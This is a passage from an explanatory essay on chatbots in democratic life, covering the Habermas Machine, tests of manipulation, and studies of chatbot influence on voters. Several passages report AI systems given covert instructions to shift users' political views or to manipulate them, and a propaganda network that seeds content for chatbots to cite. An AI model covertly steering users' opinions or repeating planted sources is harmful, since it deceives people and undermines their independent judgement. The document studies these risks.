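Ordinary campaigning can have this effect without any deception. If one candidate for county judge has a three-line biography on the court's website and the other has published thirty pages about her views, a chatbot asked to compare them will have much more to report about the second. Velez told The Philadelphia Inquirer that current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal. He would prefer tools that draw on a checked database of candidates and their policies instead of the whole internet.

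A partisan group could go further and publish a site that looks like a local newspaper. Visitors might notice that it has no named editor or that every story attacks the same party. But if a chatbot cited the site, its users would see only a sentence about the candidate and a link with a plausible name. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network seems to target chatbots in a similar way.

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots debunked false narratives from foreign propaganda about three-quarters of the time. Google's Gemini, for example, traced one claim to a Russian campaign to deflect blame for a military strike. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, said a fair assessment would compare chatbots with older search tools, which were never neutral either.

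The test probably shows chatbots at their best, because journalists and fact-checkers often publish rebuttals of well-known propaganda, and a chatbot can find those too. If nobody has rebutted a false story about a county judge, the chatbot has nothing to check it against. Voters are also most likely to ask a chatbot for advice in this kind of race.

### One summary for many voters

The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* points out that a chatbot gives a single fluent answer, whereas a search engine offers a list of sources. If a few companies' chatbots answer millions of people, many voters will make the same mistakes.

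Suppose 10,000 people vote on a ballot measure with a confusing clause about who pays. If each of them reads it alone and has a 10 per cent chance of misunderstanding it, about 1,000 will get it wrong, probably in different ways. If they all instead rely on the same chatbot, which also has a 10 per cent chance of misreading the clause, there is a 90 per cent chance that nobody gets it wrong and a 10 per cent chance that all 10,000 do, in the same way. The expected number of mistaken voters is 1,000 in both cases. A trial that compares average knowledge, as Luettgau and colleagues' did, could not distinguish between them, although only in the second case could a mistake decide the vote.

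This is an extreme case, because people use different chatbots and even a single chatbot words its answers differently each time. But differently worded answers aren't independent if they rest on the same sources or share the same slant, as those of the models in the IssueBench study largely did.

A shared summary also has advantages. If it is accurate and includes the best arguments on each side, voters can argue from the same facts, which fragmented media rarely allow. A chatbot can also expose people who would never go to a public meeting to opposing arguments, which Manin considered essential. But they still miss the chance to show their opponents what they have overlooked.

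It also matters whether others can see the summary. A ballot measure's supporters can't correct a mistake in an answer they never see, and if the MIT team is right that answers vary by user, they can't count on finding it by asking the chatbot themselves. If everyone got the same answer, a mistake would reach more people but be easier to find, because critics would see it in their own answers.

### Has anyone measured an effect on the result?

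As of early December 2026, nobody had published a measurement of how chatbots affected the result of any midterm race. Anthropic's figures from after the election describe what people asked Claude, but can't show how they voted or what they would have done without it.

Voters' requests for advice are especially hard to study. People who ask a chatbot about a judicial race probably differ from people who skip that part of the ballot, so the chatbot might not be the cause of any difference in how they vote. The basic income experiment avoided this problem by assigning chatbots at random, but it tested remarks that users hadn't asked for.

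AI texting would be easier to measure. A campaign could leave out a random tenth of its phone list, then check state voting records to see whether the people it texted voted more often. Those records don't show whom people voted for, so the campaign would have to run a survey to learn that. It might not publish the results. Santalucia told NPR that candidates don't want to share their "secret sauce" and aren't sure how the public will feel about it.

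## The Habermas Machine: an AI that drafts group statements

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind tested a system for groups that have to state a shared position. Each member writes to the system in private, and it drafts a statement that all of them might endorse. The researchers called it the Habermas Machine because, in their reading, Habermas held that rational people who deliberate under ideal conditions will reach agreement.

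The Habermas Machine works like a caucus mediator, who meets each party to a dispute privately and then proposes terms they might all accept. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *Science*, October 2024) describes how the system works and reports experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom.

### From five opinions to one statement

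A group usually had five members, who answered a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each spent five minutes writing a short paragraph, and then the process went as follows:

1. A language model reads all the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
2. A second model reads each member's opinion and predicts how that member would rank the 16 drafts.
3. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats these three steps to produce several winners.
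4. The members rank those winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
5. Each member privately criticises the chosen statement. The system drafts again with the criticisms as extra input, and the members rank the new versions.
6. The members choose between the best first statement and the best revised one.

This took about 15 minutes per question. Members knew that an algorithm wrote the statements, and they never spoke to one another.

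Both models began as versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The researchers trained the drafting model on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the predicting model on earlier participants' rankings. The predicting model gives each draft a score for each member. The gap between two scores corresponds to a probability:

chance that a member prefers draft A to draft B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

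The chance is 50 per cent if the scores are equal and 73 per cent if A scores one point higher. Sorting a member's scores from high to low gives the predicted ranking.

### Three residents and three drafts

Suppose a bus passenger, a driver and a shopkeeper write to the machine about Station Road, and it produces three drafts. Draft A asks for a bus lane all day. Draft B asks for one in the morning rush only, with space for deliveries. Draft C would leave the road alone and retime the traffic lights. The second model predicts these rankings:

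| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | A | B | C |
| Driver | C | B | A |
| Shopkeeper | B | C | A |

Each draft has one first place, so counting first choices would produce a tie. The machine instead uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. The driver and the shopkeeper prefer B to A, and the passenger and the shopkeeper prefer B to C. B wins both pairs by two to one, so the machine shows B to the members.

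The method also handles near-duplicates, which matters when one model writes all 16 drafts. If the machine had produced two slightly differently worded versions of B, they would not have split B's support and let another draft win.

The result depends on the predictions, though. Suppose the shopkeeper wrote only that his customers need somewhere to park, and the model wrongly predicts that he would rank C first and B second. C then beats both A and B by two to one. He can still rank B first if another run of the system happens to show it to him. Otherwise he can only ask for something like B in his criticism.

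In a later essay, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) compare poor predictions to a confusing ballot paper. Language models may misjudge the preferences of people who write non-standard English or have trouble putting their views into words. They suggest showing members the predictions so that members can correct them. This would be worth doing because the simulated election contributed more than any other part of the system to how strongly groups endorsed the statements.

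### Machine against amateur

To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators were trained and could earn a bonus for every statement the group preferred. The other members compared the mediator's statement with the machine's and preferred the machine's 56 per cent of the time.

That is a modest lead over amateurs, and the study did not include professional mediators. The machine's statements were about 20 words longer, but members still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but saw no difference in how fairly the statements summarised the members' opinions or whether they included the minority's view.

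This comparison did not include a round of criticism. In other groups that criticised the first statement, members preferred the revised statement 64 to 68 per cent of the time. People may value something more after working on it, so the researchers also had 50 groups compare revisions that used their criticisms with revisions from a version of the machine that was not given the criticisms. The groups preferred the revisions that used their criticisms.

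### Did the members come to agree?

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question. If four of five members say taxes are too high and one disagrees, the gap is 80 minus 20, or 60 points. The gap grew by about 8 points on average after members used the machine. In a group of five, one person joining the majority adds 40 points, so the average change equals one such switch in every five discussions. The share of unanimous groups in the first set rose from 23 to 39 per cent.

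When asked directly, members reported no change of view in 60 per cent of discussions and a move towards the group in 30 per cent. Yet in two-thirds of discussions, members said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original paragraph. The group may have convinced them, or they may have preferred the statement's style. In Röttger and colleagues' study of writing assistance, which involved no group, people preferred an AI version of their own opinion about as often.

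In another 75 groups, members read and rated one another's opinions instead of the machine's statements, and their agreement did not increase. They could not reply to each other or ask questions, and they had no round of criticism, though the article's summary describes this as directly exchanging views without mediation. The experiment therefore shows that the machine's procedure brought people closer together than reading a few paragraphs did, but it did not compare the machine with a conversation.

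The AI may not have been essential for members' views to converge. They converged to a similar degree when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's. The researchers suggest that caucus mediation itself may be the cause, whether a human or an AI does it.

### How much did the minority count?

A system built to win the widest endorsement could write only what the majority thinks. To check whether this had happened, the researchers used a program that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers. For each question, they drew a line between the numbers for "No, I disagree" and "Yes, I agree", and located every opinion and group statement along it. They could then estimate how much the minority's opinions had moved the statement towards the minority's side.

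Minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 36 per cent, probably because people in the minority had more to object to in the first statement and the revised statements incorporated their objections. The measure is rough, since a paragraph's place on the line explained only about 41 per cent of the variation in how members rated their own positions. It also measures only which side a statement leans to, so it can't show whether the statement omits the reason a minority cares about most.

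Opinions still tended to move towards the majority. The majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent of discussions, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

### A citizens' assembly on screen

In April and May 2023, the researchers held an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to resemble the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. The participants met for three weekly one-hour sessions and used the machine in small groups to discuss nine questions. Citizens' assemblies usually hear from experts first, but this one did not.

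Agreement within groups rose as before, and on five questions opinion shifted in the same direction across the groups. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. More people also favoured encouraging national pride, a higher minimum wage and reaching net zero emissions, though the evidence for these three shifts was weaker. Views on Brexit did not change.

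Habermas might have hoped for such a result, since separate discussions seemed to lead people to similar conclusions. But all the groups had the same mediator, and most of the shifts were towards positions usually associated with the left. To check for slant, the researchers tested whether groups whose statements leaned further towards "agree" also moved further that way, and found no clear link. That test could not detect a slant that was the same in every group. The assembly also had no comparison group that discussed the nine questions without the machine. In the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, people's opinions moved in a progressive direction whether they did their research with a chatbot or a search engine, so a slanted mediator isn't the only possible explanation.

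### "Not in his name"

Habermas had not agreed to the use of his name, according to the European Cultural Foundation's *The Public Thinker and the Private Platform* (2025). He objected in an article in the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* on 16 April 2025. *Habermas distances himself from Google's “Habermas Machine”* (2025), a blog post about the article, reports that he thought his name was apparently being used for promotion and that the researchers had misunderstood his theory. DeepMind replied that it did not intend to use his name for any future project or service.

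The researchers had some basis for the name, since Habermas's discourse principle is also about what everyone affected could agree to. But the principle means agreement they could reach through discourse, which the machine leaves out.

In *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, Palomo Hernández develops this objection by asking what idea of democracy is built into the design. He points out that in Habermas's late work, people who argue must be open to agreement but need not reach it, and that Habermas even called consensus unattainable. A discussion may have gone well if it ends with both sides knowing exactly why they disagree. But the machine always has to produce a statement, and its designers judge it by how many people endorse that statement. Palomo Hernández also objects that members only write and rank, always alone. He thinks the machine should help them argue with one another instead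 of processing the opinions they supply.

Some of his other criticisms are weaker. He calls the machine's standard of fairness utilitarian because it picks the statement with the highest total predicted agreement. A 2022 version did this, but the system in the *Science* article compares rankings. He also objects that citizens had no control over the agenda, because a language model wrote the questions and the designers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. But he acknowledges that a town could use the machine with its own questions.

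### Is technology the wrong kind of remedy?

Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, place the machine in a wider trend of "technosolutionism", a term they take from the writer Evgeny Morozov for the belief that technology can solve social problems. One of their examples is a panel of citizens that the European Union convened in 2023 to discuss virtual worlds. The organisers gave participants headsets and had them create avatars in a virtual version of the European Commission, but ran the online session almost entirely by ordinary video call. For another panel, the organisers used an image generator to create portraits of people whom the policy might help. Several of the portraits showed women of colour, who were mostly missing from the panel.

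Oleart and Palomo Hernández think engineers are working on the wrong problem. Even if citizens' assemblies were cheaper, larger or faster, people would still attend them as individuals, without the parties, unions and movements that give citizens power. The Habermas Machine takes this further, in what they call "deliberation without citizens". They also distrust Google's motives, although they report that the designers say they don't plan to use the machine publicly.

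Much of this is an argument against citizens' assemblies in general, and readers who value them may not accept it. But it shows a practical weakness in any group statement. A motorists' association that the council ignores can return next month with more members, while five people who endorsed a statement on a screen and never met have no way to insist on it.

### The designers' reply

In the 2026 essay, Tessler and colleagues defend the approach with a trilemma from the political scientist James Fishkin. Democratic methods are meant to involve many people, give everyone an equal say, and get citizens to think carefully about the issues, but existing methods sacrifice at least one of these aims. An election, for instance, includes everyone equally but does not require anyone to deliberate.

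The designers argue that human mediators can compete with the machine in a group of five but could not combine a thousand opinions. They cite a US public consultation on allocating donor kidneys, which doctors and patients praised but which took 20 years. For a town of 1,000 residents, they suggest 100 online tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine these statements ten at a time, and then combine the ten results. Residents could check each stage.

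The 2023 experiments did not test this, and the designers warn that statements for large groups could become short and bland. Unusual ideas could also be lost. If only one resident has thought of moving the bus stop, and each of three rounds of drafting has an even chance of dropping the idea, it reaches the final statement one time in eight.

The case for equality rests on the voting rule. Every predicted ranking counts the same, though a town could choose a rule that gives minorities more weight. Rankings also stop members from gaining influence by exaggerating how strongly they feel, but not by other kinds of dishonesty, as the designers acknowledge. On Station Road, the driver's honest ranking of the drafts is C, B, A, and B would win. If he instead writes that a lane with changing hours would be worst of all, the model may predict C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each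 by two to one, and the vote is a tie. If the system breaks ties at random, C now has a one-in-three chance of winning, but so does A, the draft he likes least. Property owners on Station Road might have reason to try this, though participants in an experiment have little.

The designers make their largest concessions about deliberation. The machine doesn't check facts, so ill-informed opinions can lead to an ill-informed statement. They propose giving members balanced information beforehand, or letting a human facilitator edit the machine's drafts. They also accept that members who never meet may not develop trust or empathy. In surveys, participants usually felt they had influenced the result and almost never felt pressured to adopt a view.

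The essay also answers the complaint about forced agreement. It uses "common ground" to mean what people accept for the purposes of a discussion, whether or not they believe it. A statement can therefore record that the group agrees on faster buses and disagrees about parking. This is a good answer if the machine writes such statements. But the researchers trained it on endorsement, and people may endorse a vague sentence about "balancing the needs of all road users" more than an exact account of the dispute.

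Other systems use similar methods for narrower tasks. Supernotes, a 2025 tool that one of the machine's developers helped create, drafts social media fact-checking notes that people with different views might accept. Its designers call the early evidence promising.

### Keep the models out of the council chamber?

Philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, would keep language models out of formal decisions. Their main concern is whether people on the losing side can check that they lost fairly. After a majority vote, they can count the hands. If a model decides which statement represents the group, they cannot inspect how it got from people's opinions to the result, or rule out tampering. Lazar and Manuali also suspect that generated statements attract support by being vague enough to hide disagreement, and that people would not stay as calm as they did in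 these experiments if they had something to lose.

The first objection applies only partly to the Habermas Machine, because group members rank the final candidate statements themselves. The driver could check the count of those rankings, but not why the machine showed him those statements and no others, which may matter more.

Generative Social Choice uses GPT-4 to write a short list of statements instead of a single one. Any group that is large and united enough should find its view in one of them. In a test on abortion policy, 84 per cent of participants said that the statement assigned to them captured their view excellently or exceptionally. A council that received such a list would learn what residents disagree about but would still have to make the decision itself.

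Lazar and Manuali see more promise in the informal public sphere, where models could translate official documents, explain them in simple language, help people find information and improve the selection of posts on social media. They add that models at the time were not yet reliable enough for this. Keeping models out of formal decisions protects the procedure but does little to protect the opinions people bring to it, because a company can slant a model's private answers without anyone else seeing them. A council meeting is easier to scrutinize because it has minutes and opponents are present.

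In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) proposes that representatives consult language models instead of human experts, then debate and vote without the models. Experts are scarce and expensive, he argues, and often explain their subject badly. A model is available to every representative at any hour, can combine several disciplines and has no career to protect. Representatives could also explore a question on their own before hearing their party's position.

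Špecián worries less about invented facts than about developers imposing their values through what a model emphasises or leaves out. He expects debate to expose many such problems and voting to cancel out the remaining errors. He also proposes training models for the purpose under democratically approved rules, teaching representatives how to question them, and using several independent models that criticise one another and write dissenting opinions.

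Errors cancel out only if they differ from one representative to the next. If 300 councillors consult the same model and it overlooks the effect of a bus lane on side streets, the vote will not correct the omission. Using several models helps only if they really differ, and the models in the IssueBench study had very similar stances. The dissenting opinions are therefore the most useful of his safeguards, provided someone other than the developer decides which objections the models must consider.

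### Is it a common will if nobody persuaded anybody?

Suppose the three residents of Station Road all endorse draft B. The passenger accepts it because it is the most she can get, the driver because it leaves him the road for most of the day, and the shopkeeper because it protects his deliveries. None of them has accepted anyone else's reason. Habermas would call this a compromise. He accepted fair compromises, so the council could properly act on B, but the residents have not reached a shared understanding of what is fair on their road.

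The procedure resembles Rousseau's theory more than Habermas's, because the members judge without communicating and a common position emerges from their judgements. The predicting model does something like Kant's test of a moral rule, in which one person imagines everyone else's position. Habermas objects that nobody can do this for others. The machine partly meets this objection, since the members judge the drafts for themselves, but they do so alone.

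Persuasion can still take place. The driver may change his mind when he reads the shopkeeper's point about deliveries in the draft. Manin thought that people form their wills by hearing the other side, and they can hear some of it through an intermediary, but they can't question it. If the driver wonders why ten minutes matter so much to the passenger, he can write that in his criticism, but his criticism goes only to the machine, so she can't tell him that she loses an hour's pay when she is late.

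It is also unclear who will defend the statement, which may begin with "We believe" though a model wrote every sentence. In Monti's view, a resident who adopts a machine's argument can stand behind it as long as she discloses its source and answers objections. A member who ranked B highly has not yet done that. She might do it at a public hearing, where the shopkeeper and the driver could find out whether they had understood the text the same way.

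This makes the machine more useful at the start of a meeting than as a replacement for one. Researchers could test whether the meeting adds anything by having half the groups discuss their winning statement in person and sending the other half home. A month later, they could ask everyone whether they still endorsed the statement and could explain why the other members of their group had endorsed it. They could also ask whether the driver would accept a council decision to extend the bus lane to the whole day.

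## Tests for legitimate influence, and one that has been measured

Suppose the driver on Station Road comes to accept an all-day bus lane. He may have learned how many people a full bus carries, or a chatbot may have frightened him with an accident that never happened. A survey would record the same change of opinion in both cases, so to tell legitimate influence from illegitimate, researchers need a standard based on more than the size of the change. Philosophers have proposed several, but each misclassifies some clear cases.

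### Exploiting weak points

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weak points in how that person decides. Their companion article, *Online Manipulation* (2019), begins with journalists' discovery that Facebook let advertisers target teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless". A teenager who sees such an advert may not know why it appeared at that moment. She may also lose money, but Susser and colleagues consider the harm to her autonomy deeper.

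The hidden instruction in the basic income experiment meets only half of this definition. It was covert, but two sentences about cash payments don't exploit a weakness, unless a person's trust in a helpful assistant counts as one.

A bigger problem is that people also manipulate one another openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure as examples. A chatbot that asked a resident for the eighth time whether she had signed the petition would be nagging her without hiding anything.

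The philosopher Robert Noggle tries to cover both kinds with his Mistake Account, in which manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief, a fear out of proportion to the danger, or attention fixed on something trivial. It may also be akrasia, acting against one's own better judgment, as when the nagged parent buys the phone while still thinking it a bad idea. The account also explains why few people object to photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets. The photographs work on emotion, and smokers may learn nothing new from them, but fear is an appropriate response to lung cancer.

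Peer pressure is harder for Noggle's account to explain. A man might sign a petition about a bus lane because his friends would otherwise stop speaking to him, and he might be right that the friendships matter more to him than the bus lane. He would then have made no mistake, but many people would still say that his friends manipulated him.

Most definitions of manipulation assume a manipulator who intends something, which makes them hard to apply to chatbots. Michael Klenk's account requires only negligence. On his account, someone manipulates by using a method of influence without caring whether it shows people any reason to do or think what the manipulator wants. This covers a campaign that uses a reward model to pick whichever reply will shift opinion furthest, but not a developer who looked for a slant that nobody chose and tried to remove it, even if some of the slant remained.

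Other philosophers doubt that any definition will work. Shlomo Cohen treats manipulation as a cluster of features, such as exploiting vulnerabilities and hiding what one is doing, which an act can have to varying degrees. Anne Barnhill suggests that in practice people should identify the feature that bothers them and ask whether influence of that sort is wrong. Most philosophers think manipulation is sometimes justified, for example to stop someone from going back to an abusive partner, though it would be better to find another way. So calling a chatbot manipulative gives a reason to object to it but doesn't establish that its influence is unjustified.

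### Would it survive disclosure?

Another test is what would happen if people knew about the influence. In *The Ethics of Nudge*, Bovens (2008) applies this idea to nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented without removing any of them. In his main example, a school cafeteria puts healthy food at the start of the line because students tend to take what they see first. A sign explaining the arrangement might make it less effective. Bovens says nudges of this kind "work best in the dark". If legitimate influence had to work just as well after disclosure, the cafeteria would fail this test, though hardly anyone thinks it wrongs the students.

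Bovens therefore proposes a weaker condition. He imagines a government that fights obesity by inserting pictures of happy carrot-eaters into a television programme, too briefly for viewers to notice. The government could announce that it uses such pictures, but viewers still couldn't tell when they were seeing one, or whether someone had slipped in an advertisement for the president. In the cafeteria, an attentive student can see how the food is arranged and work out why. Bovens thinks that a nudge is acceptable only if anyone who is watchful could, in principle, detect each instance of it. (He lists other conditions too, such as whether the nudge fits what the person wants overall.)

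By this standard, a chatbot with a secret political instruction is more like the carrot example than the cafeteria example. A user who reads two sentences against basic income can't tell from the answer whether an instruction produced them. Auditors might find out. Bovens considers a similar safeguard, in which experts with special equipment could monitor the government's broadcasts, but he thinks people also want to be able to unmask manipulation themselves. Publishing the complete system prompt would come closer to meeting his condition than an audit that only specialists can carry out.

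Some influence remains effective and objectionable even when people are told about it. When Williams-Ceci and colleagues warned writers about slanted autocomplete suggestions, the warning didn't reduce their effect or make them fair. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* similarly argues that a nudge can be unacceptable even if it satisfies the publicity principle, which defenders of nudging took from the philosopher John Rawls. The principle forbids a government to adopt policies that it couldn't defend openly to its own citizens.

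De Marco and Douglas argue in *Nudge Transparency Is Not Required for Nudge Resistibility* that people may be able to resist a nudge that isn't transparent. The basic income experiment, in which opinions hardly moved on average, seems to support this. If they are right, disclosure matters less for protecting the individual user. It would still matter for holding a company to account, because the public can't object to an instruction it doesn't know about.

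### Reaching the truth by a bad route

Perhaps the method of influence matters less than whether people end up with true beliefs. Luettgau and colleagues used this kind of standard to compare chatbots with search engines. The philosopher Moti Gorin uses a related idea when he defines manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.

But people can reach true beliefs by bad means. Suppose the number 12 bus really does lose ten minutes every morning, and a chatbot convinces a resident of this by inventing a nurse who missed her connection. Massimo Renzo's account of manipulation allows for such cases, because it includes getting people to do what they have reason to do, but for the wrong reason.

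Honest arguments can also lead to bad outcomes. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone who is persuaded, with good arguments, to serve a child a nutritious meal and doesn't know that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

Many political questions also can't be settled by facts alone. Whether motorists should give up a lane to bus passengers, for example, depends partly on what is fair. On such questions, a truth test can assess the figures people rely on but not the conclusion they draw.

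### Who gets to influence whom?

The tests so far concern a single person and whatever influences her. In a democracy, it also matters how much influence each participant has. Schmidt's *Power to Nudge* sets out the case of critics of nudging, who fear that a government could impose its will through methods too inconspicuous for citizens to control. The same worry applies to a company whose chatbot advises half a town, even if each of its answers would be acceptable coming from a neighbour. This worry is close to Monti's charge of domination.

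Habermas's condition of equal voice gives people the same chance to speak, but not the same success. If an engineer tells a hearing on Station Road that the bridge can't carry any more buses, and 600 people change their minds, the engineer has far more influence than any other speaker, but nobody has reason to complain. Requiring everyone to have the same effect on opinion would rule out cases like this, which are some of the best moments in public debate.

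An equal chance isn't enough either. If the bus company and the motorists' association each have a chatbot that lies to residents, and the two are equally persuasive, neither side has an unfair advantage. Residents' opinions may even balance out, but they would still be worse informed than before and no better able to say what they want. The engineer passes the tests of truth and disclosure and the chatbots fail both, which is a good reason to use several tests together.

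### Sorting chatbot replies by mechanism

El-Sayed and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, try to make the distinction usable for chatbot developers. They divide persuasion into rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence, and manipulation, which exploits biases and mental shortcuts or misrepresents information in ways likely to degrade a person's decision-making. They also distinguish the harm done by the process of manipulation, whatever its result, from harmful outcomes, which either kind of persuasion can cause.

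They concentrate on the process because a developer can rarely predict the outcome. A chatbot that persuades people to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. But a developer can look for deception or fearmongering in a model's replies before anyone uses it. The paper groups such techniques into six mechanisms and ranks them by how likely they are to harm the process. The examples here are invented:

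| Risk | Mechanism | What a chatbot might do on Station Road |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Deception and lack of transparency | Claim to be a traffic engineer |
| Higher | Manipulative strategies | Exaggerate the danger to children |
| Intermediate | Anthropomorphism (seeming human) | Say that it worries about elderly passengers |
| Intermediate | Trust and rapport | Praise the user's good sense |
| Intermediate | Alteration of the choice environment | List only the benefits of the lane |
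| Lower | Personalisation | Mention the hospital stop to a pensioner |

El-Sayed and colleagues admit that this ranking is inexact and that real conversations mix the two kinds of persuasion. A fitness coach, for example, may cite good medical evidence and also shame a client about his body. In politics, selective information seems more serious than the ranking implies. Someone who asks a chatbot about a ballot measure can often recognise flattery, but can't see an argument the chatbot left out. Personalisation also looks more serious when a hidden campaign uses it to tell each household something different, though the paper notes that personalisation can make other manipulative techniques more effective.

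Some of the same researchers later tested the approach on people in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine studies with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The researchers gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal of moving participants towards one side of a question about public policy, finance or health. In one condition, they told it to use specific manipulative techniques. In another, they told it not to deceive anyone or make things up. A comparison group read one-sided information cards instead. Participants then had a chance to act on their opinions, including by committing money.

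The model used manipulative techniques when told to, and it changed some people's beliefs and behaviour. But how often it used these techniques did not consistently predict how much people changed. Results also differed between countries and topics, so a model that seems harmless on health questions in Britain might be harmful on political questions in India.

Counting suspicious sentences is an unreliable way to measure a chatbot's influence, because a model with few of them may still influence people strongly and one with many may have little effect. Measuring how much people changed their minds also doesn't show how much of the change was due to manipulation, since some of it may have come from good arguments. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for that reason.

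### Can a chatbot stay neutral?

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that a developer can't avoid these problems by building a chatbot that takes no side. A position halfway between two camps is still a position, and on Station Road some residents would oppose a lane that runs only in the morning rush as firmly as they would either extreme. Saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger, which here means the people who want to leave the road alone. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on particular values, such as tolerance. There are also technical obstacles. People with opinions wrote the training text and rated the answers, and because a model picks its words by chance, it could be balanced on average and still give a particular user a slanted answer.

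Fisher and colleagues conclude that developers should aim to approximate political neutrality, and they describe eight ways to do so. Four apply to single answers. A chatbot can refuse to answer, change the subject to something related and harmless, present all reasonable views, or take a side and label the answer as biased. Each has drawbacks. For example, refusing leaves people uninformed, and presenting every reasonable view may give a weak one more credit than it deserves.

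Three more apply to a system as a whole. It can treat all users and comparable topics alike, adapt to each user's politics, or come with documentation of its leanings, which the paper compares to a nutrition label. The eighth applies to the market, where people could choose among chatbots with different slants, as they do with newspapers. Fisher and colleagues acknowledge that this market doesn't exist yet, because most current models lean the same way.

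Some of these approximations conflict. A chatbot can't both treat all users alike and match each user's politics. If it matches the driver's politics, he also hears mainly from his own side and misses the opposing arguments that Manin considered essential.

Fisher and colleagues also checked which approach several models took. On questions of political opinion, GPT-4o presented several views 99 per cent of the time, while DeepSeek's R1 took a side without saying so in about 21 per cent of its answers. The researchers wanted direct answers to questions about universal human rights, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views 69 per cent of the time. These figures depend on the researchers' judgment of which questions deserve balance. GPT-4o also labelled all the answers, including its own, and a check by human raters found only 75 per cent agreement.

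All eight approximations concern what chatbots write or which chatbots people can choose. An answer that looks balanced may still shift most readers' views in one direction, and whether that is good depends on what they would have concluded after a fair discussion.

### Why use a deliberative poll as the standard?

Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, try to measure this by comparing chatbots with deliberative polls, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens, then give them balanced briefing materials that experts have checked. The participants discuss the issues in small groups, put questions to experts who disagree, and then retake the survey. The result is meant to show what the public would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue properly.

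A procedure makes a useful standard because people who disagree about a policy may still agree on a fair way to discuss it. Supporters and opponents of a wealth tax disagree about which way a chatbot should move opinion, but both might accept that a random group of citizens changes its mind legitimately when it has good information and includes people from both sides. It counts in chatbots' favour if they move people as such discussions do, while a very different effect may mean something is wrong.

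Hewitt and colleagues give three reasons for trusting the polls, which roughly match the tests of fair influence, truth and respect for judgment. First, talking with people who disagree doesn't obviously favour any party. Second, participants learn facts and arguments they would otherwise have missed, and studies have found that they know more afterwards. Third, participants who change their minds do so mainly for reasons they recognise as good. This last claim is plausible but hard to check, since people in small groups can also give in to a confident speaker.

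### Sixty-five proposals and a chat about travel

The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023. More than half were about how chatbots should behave and came from a poll called the Meta Community Forum. The rest came from a series of polls called America in One Room and concerned taxes, benefits, energy and voting, such as a national holiday on election day or a payment of $1,000 a month to every adult.

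They then recruited 4,088 Americans online, who rated a group of related proposals from 0 to 10. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three-quarters of the participants discussed the proposals with their model, and the rest talked to theirs about travel. The travel group served as a control, because using any chatbot for ten minutes might change what people think about chatbots.

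Unlike in most experiments on persuasion, nobody told the models to persuade. The only standing instruction for the political conversations was to keep the model's name and company secret. Participants started with an editable message asking the chatbot to be their discussion partner, and sent 6.6 messages on average. Afterwards they rated the proposals again, and about 44 per cent said the conversation had changed their views.

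To compare the chatbots with the polls, the researchers calculated the average change on each proposal. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after the conversations, both for the America in One Room proposals (p = 0.02) and for those about chatbots (p = 0.01). A p-value of 0.02 means that if there were no real link, chance would produce one at least this strong in about 2 of 100 such experiments. In the travel group, the researchers found no sign of a link (p = 0.46 and 0.26).

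The p-values show that the link is probably real, but not how strong it is. The overall link could be significant even if opinion on some proposals moved in opposite directions. The comparison with the travel group is also less decisive because that group was only a third as large as the other, which would have made a weak link harder to detect. A direct test of the difference between the two groups would be stronger evidence.

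The six models affected opinions in much the same way, although participants found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable and rated GPT-5 lower on most of these qualities. People's impressions of a chatbot are therefore a poor guide to how it influences them.

### The same direction, but not the same effect

The polls also brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, narrowing the gap between the two parties' average ratings across the proposals by 0.31 points (p = 0.02). After the chatbot conversations, the gap was 0.03 points wider, which is indistinguishable from no change. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it needs repeating.

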